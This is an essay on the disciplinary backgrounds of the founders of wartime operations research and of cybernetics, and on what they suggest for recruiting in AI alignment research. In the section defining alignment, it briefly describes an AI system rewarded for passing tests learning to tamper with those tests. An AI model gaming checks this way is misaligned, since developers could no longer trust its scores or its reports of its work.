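# The disciplinary mix that built new safety-critical research fields, and what it suggests for AI alignment

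## What counts as a disciplinary mix and as a new field

The disciplinary mix of a research group or field is the set of subjects its members trained in, the share of members from each subject, and how far apart the subjects are. The mix matters most at the start of a field, because nobody can have a degree in a subject that universities do not yet teach. Operations research (the scientific study of how to run military and, later, commercial operations), cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), epidemiology (the study of disease in populations) and reliability engineering (the study of how often equipment fails, and why) all drew their first workers from other subjects, such as physics, mathematics, physiology, medicine and electrical engineering. AI alignment research is in a similar position now, and its funders and employers have to decide which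 kinds of training to look for. The older fields offer some of the best evidence they have, though it is easy to misread.

### Disciplines and backgrounds

Chemistry is a discipline, while water is a topic that chemists, geologists and economists all study. In a review of the concept, Hammarfelt treats disciplines primarily as institutions that award degrees, run departments and journals, and control a labour market. Hammarfelt also reproduces a list of six criteria from Krishnan: an object of research, specialist knowledge about it, theories, a technical vocabulary, methods, and a presence in universities as a taught subject. Most universities have a physics department but fewer have one for astronomy, so under some definitions physics is a discipline and astronomy may not be. A field is defined more loosely, as a group of researchers who work on a common set of problems, whether or not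 anyone grants degrees in them.

A researcher's disciplinary background is the field in which they trained, whatever they work on now. A physicist who has spent twenty years modelling epidemics still has a background in physics. Recording this for thousands of people is awkward. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) assigns each scientist to the field of their first publication. Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018), in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, used the official classification in Italian universities, where every professor must belong to exactly one of 370 fields. That label reflects both education and present expertise. The two methods should roughly agree for someone who never changed subject, but they can differ after a pivot, meaning a move to a topic far from one's earlier work. Nearly all the people who build new fields have changed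 subject. According to *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* (2025), studies of this kind have stayed small because it is difficult to place each author in a single discipline.

The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) uses "multidisciplinary" for research in which each discipline contributes separately and keeps its own concepts and methods, and "interdisciplinary" for research that blends them. Suppose a hospital wants to know why infections keep recurring on one ward. The work is multidisciplinary if a microbiologist identifies the strain, a ventilation engineer measures the air flow, an economist estimates the cost of the lost bed-days, and each writes a separate chapter of the final report. It is interdisciplinary if the microbiologist and the engineer instead build a single model that uses air flow to predict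 where the strain will settle. The definition in the National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) also covers individuals who integrate knowledge from two or more disciplines.

### Training, literature and methods

People call a group "mixed" or "interdisciplinary" because of its members' training, the literature they cite, or the methods they use. These often go together, but each is a poor predictor of the others.

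Abramo and colleagues compared authors' fields with the literature they cited, counting the subject categories in the reference lists of 43,667 publications by Italian academics from 2006 to 2016. Papers with authors from several fields cited work from 7.9 categories on average, compared with 6.5 for several authors from one field and 5.6 for single authors. But papers within each group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.5 to 5 categories, about twice the gap between the highest and lowest averages. Of the 7,757 papers with authors from several fields, 4.9% (about 380) cited only one category. The most diverse reference list, on a score that combines the number of categories with their evenness and distance, was in a physicist's single-author paper on tessellations, which cited 31 categories. The sample omits papers with any author outside Italian universities, so large international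 teams are missing from it.

Researchers with different training can also use the same methods. In the 1940s the physicist Max Delbrück assembled a group of scientists to study basic questions of biology. Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* describes the group as small but diverse. Salvador Luria, an early collaborator, had trained in medicine. Despite the mix of backgrounds, the group's laboratory work was close to uniform. Its members worked on phage, a kind of virus that infects bacteria, and from 1945 a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory taught newcomers to do the same.

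A laboratory can also combine methods from several disciplines without having researchers from each of them, as when biochemists teach themselves to use a physicist's optical trap. CORDIS's *Final Activity Report Summary*, the European Union's published account of a project that interviewed bionanotechnology researchers, reports that most research projects got by with service work from other laboratories, limited recruitment and learning in-house. Only a few relied mainly on deep collaboration across disciplines or on laboratories whose researchers had many backgrounds. Rafols's *Strategies for knowledge acquisition in bionanotechnology* (2007), from the same project, noted that policy talk holds instead that such a field needs laboratories with researchers from many disciplines.

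Employers choose people, so the "mix" that matters for recruitment is the mix of training. Most of the statistical evidence on interdisciplinary research concerns reference lists, which databases record, but few databases record people's degrees. If a laboratory can learn a technique from another field through reading and practice, a benefit found in reference lists doesn't by itself justify hiring someone from that field.

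When a mix refers to the disciplines people trained in, it can vary in the number of disciplines (variety), how evenly people are spread across them (balance) and how different the disciplines are (disparity). A group of nine computer scientists and one economist has a variety of two and poor balance. A group of five physicists and five applied mathematicians is well balanced but has low disparity. Replacing the mathematicians with anthropologists would raise the disparity without changing the variety or balance. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (Rafols and Meyer, 2008) adds coherence, the extent to which the topics, tools and data connect. Rafols and Meyer measured it on reference lists, but the idea also applies to people. Researchers from ten disciplines who share a corridor but do no joint work have plenty of diversity and almost no coherence.

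A background is underweighted when the next recruit from it would add more to the field than another recruit from the dominant backgrounds. A background may be scarce because it has little to offer, so scarcity alone is not a reason to recruit from it.

### How a field forms

New fields tend to pass through four stages, with overlaps and detours. In the first stage, the problem belongs to no discipline. A few researchers notice it while doing other jobs, publish on it in the journals of their home disciplines, and train no students in it. Some may not know about the others.

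The founding generation consists of the people who work on the problem before anyone can train in it. They find one another, correspond, write together in twos and threes, and recruit others. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) describes a change that tends to come early in a field's life, after which chains of co-authorship connect nearly all its authors. The literatures they draw on may also merge. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) mapped which papers later authors cite together, and found in all three areas studied that separate clusters of literature began to merge around the time the area emerged or changed. Because the study looked back at areas that did form, it doesn't show how often literatures merge without producing a new one.

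The next sign of a new field is a shared method. First movers often invent a technique for one problem, and others then reuse it on many more. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) gives the example of the diagrams Richard Feynman drew to organise calculations in quantum physics. A shared method gives people with little else in common something to teach and criticise, as experiments on phage, the viruses that infect bacteria, did for early molecular biologists.

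Professionalization is the stage at which a field gains its own degrees, journals and posts and begins to train its own new members. The social sciences went through it between 1850 and 1945. Immanuel Wallerstein, quoted in *Interdisciplinary aspects of Knowledge Organization*, describes how the principal universities set up chairs, then departments and degrees, while scholars founded specialised journals and associations. The fields that become established this way are often combinations of older ones. At a range of universities, the number of departments rose from about 20 in 1900 to between 50 and 110 in 2000, and the National Academies attribute the increase mainly to such combinations, including biochemistry and biophysics.

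Professionalization also narrows the mix of training in a field, even where the subject matter stays broad, because once the field has its own degree, that degree becomes the normal way in. Library and information science, one of Hammarfelt's examples, drew on literary studies, psychology, sociology, management and computer science, among others, before becoming a discipline in its own right. *The Longevity of Innovation* also found that scientists tend to resemble their advisors in how widely they range across fields. A field whose founders had varied training therefore has to recruit deliberately to keep that variety.

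A field's institutions and its intellectual unity can develop in either order. According to a history that Hammarfelt cites, psychology's institutions absorbed areas such as personality and motivation much faster than psychologists could unite them intellectually, and the field became fragmented as a result.

### Safety-critical fields and alignment research

A safety-critical field is a research field whose main purpose is to prevent serious harm from a technology, an operation or a disease. Engineers usually apply the term "safety-critical" to a system, such as a brake or a flight computer. Reliability engineering qualifies as a safety-critical field because it aims to predict how often parts will fail and make failures less frequent. Aerodynamics has saved many lives, but it doesn't qualify because its purpose is to explain how air moves around bodies such as wings. Cybernetics qualifies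 only in part, because it grew partly out of wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns but its founders wanted a general theory.

Safety-critical research fields share two difficulties. First, they succeed when harm does not happen, as when a ship arrives safely or a patient stays well, so researchers need a comparison, and usually statistics, to detect success. Second, the data they need generally belong to someone else, such as a military command, a hospital or a manufacturer, and even a well-trained researcher can do little without access.

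AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and remain under human oversight. Developers train these systems on large amounts of data and then reward them for good performance, instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so what a system learns may differ from what its developers meant. A system rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, and developers cannot tell which from the score alone. Alignment researchers work on better training signals, tests that bring out bad behaviour before release, ways to read a system's internal computations, and ways to supervise systems that are faster or more capable than their supervisors. Much of this work is ordinary machine learning, but some is closer to accident investigation, experimental psychology or economics, so people disagree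 about whom the field should recruit. Many of the field's senior researchers trained before universities taught the subject, and a few companies hold much of the data researchers need.

### Did the mix cause the success?

The success of older fields whose founders came from a mix of disciplines does not show that the mix caused it. A study could test this by comparing groups that faced similar problems, with similar urgency, money and access to data and decision-makers, to see whether those with a more diverse disciplinary mix achieved more.

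The obvious rival explanation is that a field's disciplinary mix and its success have a common cause, with no causal link between them. A war or an epidemic makes a problem urgent, which brings money and access. Money lets an organiser hire from any discipline, and with access almost any competent scientist may find something useful to do. There is some evidence that money shapes the mix. According to CORDIS, the choice between collaboration, recruitment and in-house learning in the bionanotechnology projects depended partly on funding and on the supply of doctoral students.

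A field's success could also cause its disciplinary mix, because success attracts people from many disciplines. A mix measured ten years in may therefore be a result of that success. Founders also select themselves. In a magazine article, Urban reports a theory from Alex Shneider, a vaccine entrepreneur, that a certain type of scientist gravitates to the first stage of a science. If Shneider is right, temperament explains part of what looks like an effect of training.

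These explanations predict different things. If the mix mattered, the decisive method should come from a background the resident experts lacked, and the person who brought it should have arrived before the success. Groups with a single background should have missed the method, even with the same urgency and funds. If urgency, money and access were enough, single-background groups should have done about as well as mixed ones, and mixed groups without access should have made no progress. Archives can often show who arrived when and with what method, but comparison groups are much harder to find.

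General findings about teams do not show whether mixing disciplines improves research. Rafols and Meyer wrote in 2008 that they knew of no systematic evidence that more interdisciplinarity leads to better research, though many anecdotes suggested it. The National Academies summarise an earlier committee's finding that variety relevant to the task affects how well a team performs. The committee based this on research on teams outside science, and it also listed high variety among the things that make scientific collaboration harder.

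The well-known cases are also survivors. The sociologist Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, traced the phage group's growth into molecular biology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, describes Mullins's model as one in which most groups that start on such a path fail and have no effect on the course of science, while those that last need a research programme, leadership, a supporting institution, luck and money. Harvey objects that Mullins does not try to analyse how the money reaches some scientists rather than others.

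A historian who studies only the fields that succeeded could wrongly conclude that mixing disciplines helped create them. Suppose 100 groups take up problems that no existing field covers. Eighty groups combine disciplines, 20 have a single background, and one in ten of each kind founds a field. Eight of the ten new fields would then have mixed founders, even though mixed groups were no more likely to succeed.

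Everyone in a field's founding generation trained in something else, including the founders of fields that were later forgotten. So the fact that outsiders started operations research or reliability engineering is not evidence for recruiting outsiders. There would be evidence for it if groups with several distant backgrounds did better than groups with one, or if someone used their earlier training to solve a problem on which the existing experts were stuck.

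## Operations research: scientists of many backgrounds inside military commands

Operations research began in Britain in the late 1930s, when the Royal Air Force had radar but had not yet worked out how to use it to direct fighters. Researchers studied records of patrols, raids and attacks to find out how the armed forces could get more from the weapons they already had. By 1945 Britain and the United States had many operations research groups, which differed in who staffed them and how closely they worked with commanders. We can therefore partly test whether a mix of backgrounds helped, or whether urgency and access to commanders would have been enough.

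### Who the commands recruited

According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), Fighter Command formed the first section in September 1939 from the staff of a single workplace, the government's radar research station at Bawdsey. Harold Larnder led it. In a 2021 Santiago Boys interview (*David Edgerton*), the historian David Edgerton traces the field's origins to scientific civil servants who were developing radio and weapons for the government. The academics, who became more famous, came later. By the summer of 1941 the section had proved its value, and Larnder advised Coastal Command, which flew patrols against submarines and enemy shipping, on setting up its own.

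The best known of the academics was Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer. In September 1940 General Frederick Pile, who led the army's Anti-Aircraft Command, took him on as scientific adviser. Their recruits became known as "Blackett's Circus". *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (Copp, 1994) describes them as young scientific generalists. They worked first on the mechanical predictors that helped gunners aim. A much-repeated list of eleven early members has three physiologists, two mathematicians, two mathematical physicists, an astrophysicist, a general physicist, a surveyor and an army officer. Biologists and physiologists later made up most of the group.

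Blackett moved to Coastal Command in March 1941 and assembled another section there. One recruit, quoted on HistoryNet, counted three physicists, four mathematicians, two astronomers and eight physiologists and biologists, one of them an expert on the sex life of the oyster. Nearly half of these 17 people were life scientists. A Lancaster University page on the section also lists three communications experts and gives an average membership of 16 and a peak of 25, so the recruit's count probably describes the section at one particular time.

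In the United States, Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the Navy's group in April 1942. It had seven scientists within a month and more than eighty by the end of the war. Boroughs (2017), in *The Story of CNA*, a history of the research organisation that grew out of the group, lists physicists, mathematicians, chemists, biologists, geologists, actuaries and a chess champion. The section at the US Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from bases in England, recruited from a wider range of professions. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force* lists lawyers, architects, economists, business analysts and a newsman alongside the mathematicians, physicists and engineers. Gass and Assad (2011), in *History of Operations Research*, add that the section was led by a lawyer, John Harlan, who later became a Supreme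 Court justice. The Americans reasoned that a lawyer used to working with experts could master a new problem quickly and prepare a case.

These American lists have no head counts, so they establish variety but not balance.

### Why there were so many biologists

Biologists seem to have been recruited mainly because they were available. Many of Britain's physicists were already working on radar, a shortage Blackett had foreseen, so the Anti-Aircraft Command group recruited biologists and physiologists from universities around the country. Morse faced the same problem in 1942. Many of the best American scientists were already working on radar, rockets and the atomic bomb, HistoryNet reports, so Morse took people from other projects and drew on the many physical scientists he knew, especially recent graduates of MIT and Harvard. Blackett and Morse faced the same enemy and a similar shortage,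 but Blackett's section was almost half life scientists, while Morse's began with physicists and mathematicians. Both sections greatly improved attacks on submarines, which is some evidence that the exact mix mattered little.

Blackett wanted people who understood mathematics, kept an open mind and were willing to question military rules, and he was not looking for knowledge of biology. The Air Ministry history recommends much the same qualities and judges that engineers and physicists did best at the work. That judgement deserves some caution, since the history relied mainly on accounts from the sections themselves, and physicists and engineers ran several of them. One of Coastal Command's largest gains came from a biologist, Cecil Gordon, whose study of maintenance schedules doubled the hours each aircraft could fly per month. But HistoryNet attributes this gain to a simple formula and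 Gordon's forceful personality, and mentions no technique from biology.

The recruits' shared training in probability and errors of measurement may have mattered more than the differences between their fields. In a 1941 note on the new sections, Blackett argued that scientists had this training and that officers generally lacked it. In one of his examples, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50% more efficient than weapon B, but in operations A scores two successes and B scores four. Six successes are too few to show that the calculation was wrong. If crews used both weapons equally often and A really was 50% better, A would still get two or fewer of the six successes about 18% of the time. A physicist who had counted cosmic rays and a biologist who had counted bacterial colonies would both have recognised this problem.

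Porter Henry, the newsman at the Eighth Air Force, is a better example of a distant background adding something specific. The analysts had useful findings about gunnery but needed bomber crews to read and remember them, so they recruited Henry, who put the findings into a monthly magazine with comics and catchphrases. His training helped the section spread its findings, though it played no part in producing them.

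### From attack reports to a new depth setting

Coastal Command's best-documented success began when E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, studied the air attacks made on U-boats (German submarines) up to August 1941. Aircraft dropped depth charges set to explode at a chosen depth, usually 100 to 150 feet. Only about 1% of attacks had definitely sunk a U-boat, another 2.5% had probably sunk one, and a further 15% had caused some damage.

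The US Navy had a plausible reason for setting its charges to explode deep, at 75 feet. According to HistoryNet, it took the average distance at which a U-boat spotted an approaching aircraft, calculated how far the boat could dive before the aircraft arrived, and set the charges for that depth.

Williams looked at how long each U-boat had been out of sight when the attack came. In about 40% of attacks, it was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so it was close to the surface and the attacking crew knew roughly where it was. But a 250-pound depth charge destroyed a submarine only within about 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet was very unlikely to damage a boat near the surface. In the remaining attacks, the boat might well have reached the depth at which the charge exploded, but by then the crew had lost track of its position. At eight knots, about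 the fastest a U-boat could travel underwater, it would cover some 400 feet in half a minute, or twenty times the lethal radius. The existing depth settings therefore suited the boats that crews were likely to miss anyway. Williams estimated that a boat on or just below the surface was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for more than 15 seconds.

The remedy was to set depth charges to explode at a shallower depth and to concentrate on surfaced boats. Coastal Command had to wait until July 1942 for a mechanism that could fire a charge at 25 feet. Morse's group reached the same conclusion for the US Navy, which cut its setting to 25 feet and banned attacks on boats that had been underwater for more than 30 seconds. Boroughs reports that the kill rate rose fivefold, from about 2% of attacks in the first half of 1942.

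In Coastal Command, the share of attacks on visible U-boats that were lethal rose from 2 or 3% in 1941 to about 40% in 1944, but the depth setting accounts for only part of this rise. A stronger explosive arrived in April 1942. The chance of catching a U-boat within the lethal sphere varied as the cube of the radius, so a 20% larger radius would raise it by about 73% (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). Photographs of attacks later showed that crews were missing by 50 to 60 yards in range, not the 20 they claimed. Their charges fell on average about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower, because they had been trained to allow for the boat's forward movement and allowed too much. Correcting this error also made attacks more lethal.

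Williams's main idea was not new. A paper of December 1939, apparently from an analysis section attached to an RAF armament group, had already pointed out that many U-boats were near the surface when attacked and that attacks on boats long submerged would achieve little. Coastal Command's staff also knew that surfaced boats were the important targets, but the settings stayed the same. Williams supplied the numbers while working inside the headquarters that could press for the change.

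Blackett's estimate of U-boat sightings shows how little data some of this work needed. During a visit to the naval command centre in Liverpool in April 1941, Blackett compared the hours that aircraft spent searching with the time that U-boats spent on the surface, and concluded that crews should have been seeing four times as many U-boats as they did. The section later wrote the general relation as

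u = D × a × h × S

where u is the number of sightings, D the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile, a the aircraft's speed, h the hours flown and S the effective width of the strip that an aircraft searches. Suppose aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour and each searches a strip 10 miles wide. Together they sweep 1.2 million square miles. With one surfaced U-boat per 20,000 square miles, they should make 60 sightings. If they report only 15, most of the boats are probably diving before anyone sees them.

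According to HistoryNet, Blackett traced the shortfall to the aircraft's black undersides, which were meant for night bombing and stood out against a cloudy sky, and white paint solved the problem. In the Air Ministry's account, one of Coastal Command's groups had already asked in the spring of 1941 to paint its aircraft light blue underneath, and the section only encouraged experiments that others had begun. The Air Ministry's account is probably closer to the truth, because it draws on the files and the ministry had no obvious motive to play down the scientists' role.

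### Access at Coastal Command and Bomber Command

Blackett's 1941 note also explains why the scientists had to work in or near operations rooms. They needed signals, track charts and combat reports, which were generally kept secret from the technical establishments where most military scientists worked. Working close to operations also improved the data. When Morse's analysts visited American air units, they found that crews had taken little care over their reports, and one pilot said he had assumed nobody read them. According to the Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945), the Navy group's own account of its work, the group spent more than a third of its effort over 43 months on field work. Staff rotated between the field and a central office in Washington.

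Bomber Command's section also had access to its commander, at least formally. Its head, Basil Dickins, was scientific adviser to Sir Arthur Harris throughout Harris's time as commander, and section heads in the home commands could see their commander whenever they needed to. Harris praised the section's work and wanted the air force to keep such an organisation in peacetime. But the physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked there on bomber losses, says in Web of Stories' *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, recorded in 1998, that Dickins was useless because he never told Harris anything Harris did not want to hear. Dyson also believed that the command deliberately kept out people of Blackett's calibre. He still thought the analysts of bomber losses did good work and understood a fair amount of what was going on.

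Both accounts could be accurate. A section head can see the commander every day and still avoid unwelcome subjects. Dyson was junior and was speaking more than fifty years later, so he may not have known what Dickins said in private. An official history is also unlikely to contain an attack on a commander who was still alive. If Dyson is right, the scientists with access to a commander must include someone willing to deliver bad news.

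The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mix. Neither account gives the backgrounds of Bomber Command's section, which had about fifty people at its peak. Talent may also have differed. Six of Coastal Command's scientists were, or later became, Fellows of the Royal Society, in a section that never had more than about 25 members. Coastal Command could also count the U-boats it sank, which is easier than measuring how bombing affects a country's ability to fight. And its commander was glad to hear his analysts' main strategic conclusion. Williams calculated that air patrols over the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed to reach the Atlantic, could decide the campaign. Supporters of the bombing of Germany were calling those patrols a waste of aircraft. Bomber Command's analysts would have needed more courage to tell Harris that the bombing itself was failing.

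Fighter Command provides a cleaner test because its section's access changed while its staff presumably stayed much the same. In 1943 the section moved briefly from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, away from the operations and intelligence branches. Its work soon fell below standard, according to the Air Ministry, and it later returned to headquarters. The history includes no measure of the decline, and it mentions another possible cause, an influx of staff to handle routine statistics. Even so, this is probably the best British evidence that access mattered independently of who was in the group.

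In the First World War, the US Navy had tried a mixed group without access to operational commands. In 1915 the Secretary of the Navy asked the inventor Thomas Edison to head a Naval Consulting Board, with two members from each of eleven engineering societies. According to Story's *A Short History of Operations Research in the United States Navy* (1968), Edison compiled data on merchant ships sunk by submarines and found that only 6% of the sinkings had happened at night and that owners were still using their peacetime routes. He proposed that ships change their routes, cross the danger zone only at night and anchor by day in shallow harbours, where submerged submarines could not reach them. Story finds little sign that anyone acted on the proposals, and thinks this was probably because the board was a civilian body advising a civilian secretary, with no place among the officers who ran operations.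 The board mainly mixed engineering specialties, so its disparity was lower than that of Blackett's groups, but it changed very little despite the war, a sound analysis and a famous chairman.

### After 1945: degrees and mathematics

Many of the wartime scientists went back to their old subjects. Blackett returned to physics and, apart from lectures and articles, took little part in the new profession, according to *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, a biography from INFORMS, the field's American professional society. The RAF hoped that scientists would keep moving between universities and the services, but this was largely impractical. For some years, the RAF's leading practitioners were those who had learned the work during the war.

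The US Navy's group shrank to 25 scientists and then hired its first economist. Jacinto Steinhardt, the chemist who led it, later regretted not involving economists sooner, because they would have helped the group advise on which weapons the Navy needed. The lack of economists mattered more as the group's questions shifted from tactics to spending.

The field's mathematics changed quickly. In 1947 George Dantzig, then working for the US Air Force, developed the simplex method (U.S. Air Force, *Nomination of the United States Air Force for the 2017 INFORMS Prize*, 2017). The method solves linear programming problems, in which a planner wants the best value of some total, such as tons of cargo delivered, within limits on fuel, crews and aircraft. The planner chooses the amount x of each activity to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where c holds the value of each activity, A the resources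 each one uses and b the resources available. The permitted plans form a many-sided shape, and if a best plan exists, at least one corner of the shape is a best plan. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there is none.

A technique like this is much easier to teach than the ability to notice that a depth charge explodes too deep. Morse brought the subject to MIT, whose Operations Research Center opened in 1953 according to Boroughs and in 1955 according to Gass and Assad. Air Force institutions now offer bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in it. Blackett disliked the trend toward technique, and by 1951 he was arguing that a wise operational researcher looks for results so obvious that they need no elaborate statistics.

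Practitioners could also pick up methods from other fields without recruiting anyone from them. During the Korean War, John Everett, a mathematician in the Navy group, was trying to make sense of a roomful of forms on ships unloading at the congested port of Pusan. He remembered that a probability textbook he had read ended with a chapter on queueing theory, which researchers had developed for early telephone networks, and saw that it applied.

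All this reduced the need for mixed teams. Employers who could hire graduates in operations research had less reason to look for physiologists, and Edgerton describes most British work in the field as narrow and technical. The sharpest critic was Russell Ackoff, an American pioneer of the field who had trained in architecture and philosophy. In a 1979 paper, *The Future of Operational Research Is Past*, he argued that the field had come to mean a set of mathematical techniques, that its academics chose problems to fit those techniques, and that it had lost its interdisciplinary character. He also objected to optimisation, because managers face connected problems in changing conditions and the best answer to a fixed model soon goes out of date. Some British researchers shared these concerns and developed "soft" methods, which begin by helping the people involved to agree on what the problem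 is.

Defenders of the mathematical approach usually argue that it works. The U.S. Air Force reports that its analysts cut the time its largest cargo aircraft spent in overhaul from 360 days to under 250, though this comes from an application for a prize. It counts about 1,400 military and civilian analysts on its staff. These results show that a narrower field can still be useful, but they don't address Ackoff's complaint about the problems it leaves out. In 2006 the Air Force also returned to its wartime arrangement, in which someone responsible for operations research reports directly to each major commander.

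## Cybernetics: a common language without a common task

Cybernetics developed in the 1940s around the idea that machines, animals and perhaps whole societies stay on course by measuring and correcting their own errors. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, named the subject in a 1948 book. Its founders came from an even wider range of disciplines than Blackett's operations researchers, but no commander needed answers from them, and they met mainly to talk. In the United States they met at the ten Macy conferences (1946 to 1953), sponsored by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, and in Britain at the Ratio Club, a London dining club (1949 to 1958).

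### From gun aiming to the brain and society

Engineers call this kind of correction negative feedback. Suppose a motor has to turn a gun toward an aircraft, and the gun is pointing 16 degrees to one side. A sensor measures the error, the motor turns the gun back by some multiple k of that error, and the sensor measures again. The error left after each step is

new error = (1 − k) × old error

With k = 0.5, the error shrinks from 16 degrees to 8, 4, 2 and 1. The feedback is negative because the correction always opposes the error. If the correction is too strong, the error grows. With k = 2.5, the gun swings 24 degrees past the target, then 36 degrees past it the other way, and keeps swinging wider. Delay can also keep the gun from settling. With k = 1, the gun should reach the target in one step, but if every correction relies on a reading one step old, the error runs 16, 0, −16, −16, 0,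 16 and then repeats.

The same arithmetic works if the error is in body temperature or the position of a hand, and the war prepared many biologists to notice this. According to Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club*, Britain gave most of its biologists some training in electronics and drafted them into research on radar and communications. Some came to see a radar set as an artificial sense organ, and wondered whether the theory of extracting signals from radar noise might also explain vision. At least nine of the Ratio Club's 21 members had worked on radar. Two more, the neurologist John Bates and the psychologist W. E. Hick, had worked on how gunners track a target by eye.

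The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed in 1940 that the nervous system corrects itself through negative feedback, and Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth reached the same idea independently three years later. Ashby went on to build a machine, the homeostat, to show how a system might find a stable arrangement. If a disturbance pushed one of its essential variables (the equivalent of an animal's heart rate or temperature) out of range, the machine changed its own internal workings until every such variable was back within limits. When Hick wrote to Ashby in 1947 doubting that such changes would always end in stability, Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof. The homeostat was working a year later and showed that the changes could end in stability.

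The step to social groups began at a small meeting in 1942, where Rosenblueth described how feedback could produce purposeful behaviour. The audience included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Feedback is harder to apply to a social group than to a gun, because someone has to decide what the group's target is and how to measure the group's distance from it, and the members may disagree about both.

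Several participants doubted that the mathematics could be applied this broadly. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, a meeting-by-meeting summary that relies heavily on the historian Steve Heims, records a 1951 exchange about the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of decisions, which was based on a single measure of utility. Warren McCulloch, the neuropsychiatrist who chaired the conferences, replied that real decisions do not usually reduce to one measure. His objection also applies to feedback loops, which need a measurable error. In 1950 the physiologist Ralph Gerard had warned against mathematical models that no observation or experiment could check. In 1952 the engineer Julian Bigelow told the social scientists that they had surrendered to a fascination with mathematics, even though engineers like him had supplied much of it.

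The borrowing did help at least one of them. Alex Bavelas, who studied how small groups communicate, followed a loosely defined school of psychology when joining in 1948. By 1951 Bavelas was presenting structured experiments and had dropped some of the vaguer concepts.

Feedback took up less of the conferences than their reputation suggests. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who also wrote a history of the subject, sorted the roughly 54 discussions by topic. Seventeen dealt with whether a logic machine was a good model of the brain and the computer, and only seven with analogies between organisms and machines. Gerard attacked the logic-machine model from the first meeting, arguing that the brain works more by continuous variation than by on-off signals.

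### Who belonged to the two groups

The American Society for Cybernetics' *Coalescence of Cybernetics* lists 26 core members of the Macy group and gives a discipline for most of them. The society's summary of the meetings adds a psychologist named Marquis, for a total of 27. The table lists them alongside the 21 members of the Ratio Club, sorted by the descriptions in Husbands and Holland.

| Discipline | Macy core, first meeting | Macy core, all years | Ratio Club |
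|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Physics | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Engineering | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physiology, neurology and other biology | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Psychiatry | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Psychology | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Anthropology, sociology and other social science | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None given | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 27 | 21 |

The Macy group had great variety and disparity but was less balanced than it looks. Of the 24 core members with a known discipline, 12 worked on the mind or the nervous system. Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann told the first meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist, the people best placed to test that claim, ever attended.

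The Ratio Club had a narrower range, with no social scientists, but many of its members spanned two disciplines. Bates, who founded the club, wanted half of the members to be physiologists and psychologists with "electrical leanings" and half to be communications and electrical specialists with biological interests. This makes some of them hard to classify. Thomas Gold, listed in the table as a physicist, was working on the inner ear in a zoology department. Albert Uttley, one of the engineers, was a former psychologist. The labels for both groups often reflect what people worked on, which may differ from their training.

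### How the meetings worked

Frank Fremont-Smith, who organised the conferences for the Macy Foundation, told participants at the first one that each group was an experiment and would meet again if its members wanted to. McCulloch chaired all ten meetings. Members proposed guests, largely people they knew or agreed with, so the same camps tended to remain represented. Members gave talks and the others argued, often fiercely. The mathematicians and engineers repeatedly attacked psychoanalysis as unscientific, but the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie continued to present psychoanalytic ideas.

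Fremont-Smith opened each meeting by reminding the group that it needed a new common vocabulary, but progress was slow. At the second meeting, in October 1946, members tried to define "field" and "Gestalt", terms from a school of psychology which holds that people perceive organised wholes. They could not agree, and decided to wait for Wolfgang Köhler, one of the school's founders. When Köhler came a year later, McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts dismissed his theory as lacking any empirical basis. The psychologist Molly Harrower, a colleague of Köhler's, threatened to resign and eventually did. The distinction between analog and digital, which Gerard had raised in March 1946, was still causing confusion in March 1950, when Bateson asked for a clear definition.

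The conferences went through three titles in their first four meetings, and members did not agree to use "cybernetics" until the sixth, in 1949. Heinz von Foerster, an engineer who was still learning English, suggested it because he found the existing title too long.

Max Delbrück, whose phage group shared a laboratory method as the cybernetics group did not, attended a cybernetics meeting in 1948 at von Neumann's suggestion and never returned. In the 1960s he called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Memory may have made his judgment harsher, and a full day on human language was perhaps a poor introduction for a geneticist.

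The Ratio Club was less formal. Its members ate, drank beer and heard a speaker or two in a hospital basement. Bates barred professors so that younger members could speak freely, and used a table of random numbers to decide the order of the introductory talks. He tried to admit only people who had held Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared, but he made an exception for John Westcott, an engineer who had spent a year in Wiener's laboratory. At the end of the first meeting, the zoologist John Pringle asked for a mathematician or two to "keep the biologists in order", and Alan Turing and Philip Woodward joined soon after.

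The club's discussions stayed closer to a single subject, the workings of brains and brain-like machines. Members returned several times to pattern recognition and to noise in the nervous system. According to Husbands and Holland, the physiologist Horace Barlow's membership led directly to his influential use of information theory to explain how nerve cells work. The members were also younger, and about half had already worked on radar or gunnery during the war, so the narrower mix of disciplines may not explain the difference on its own.

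### A failed discipline or a successful set of ideas?

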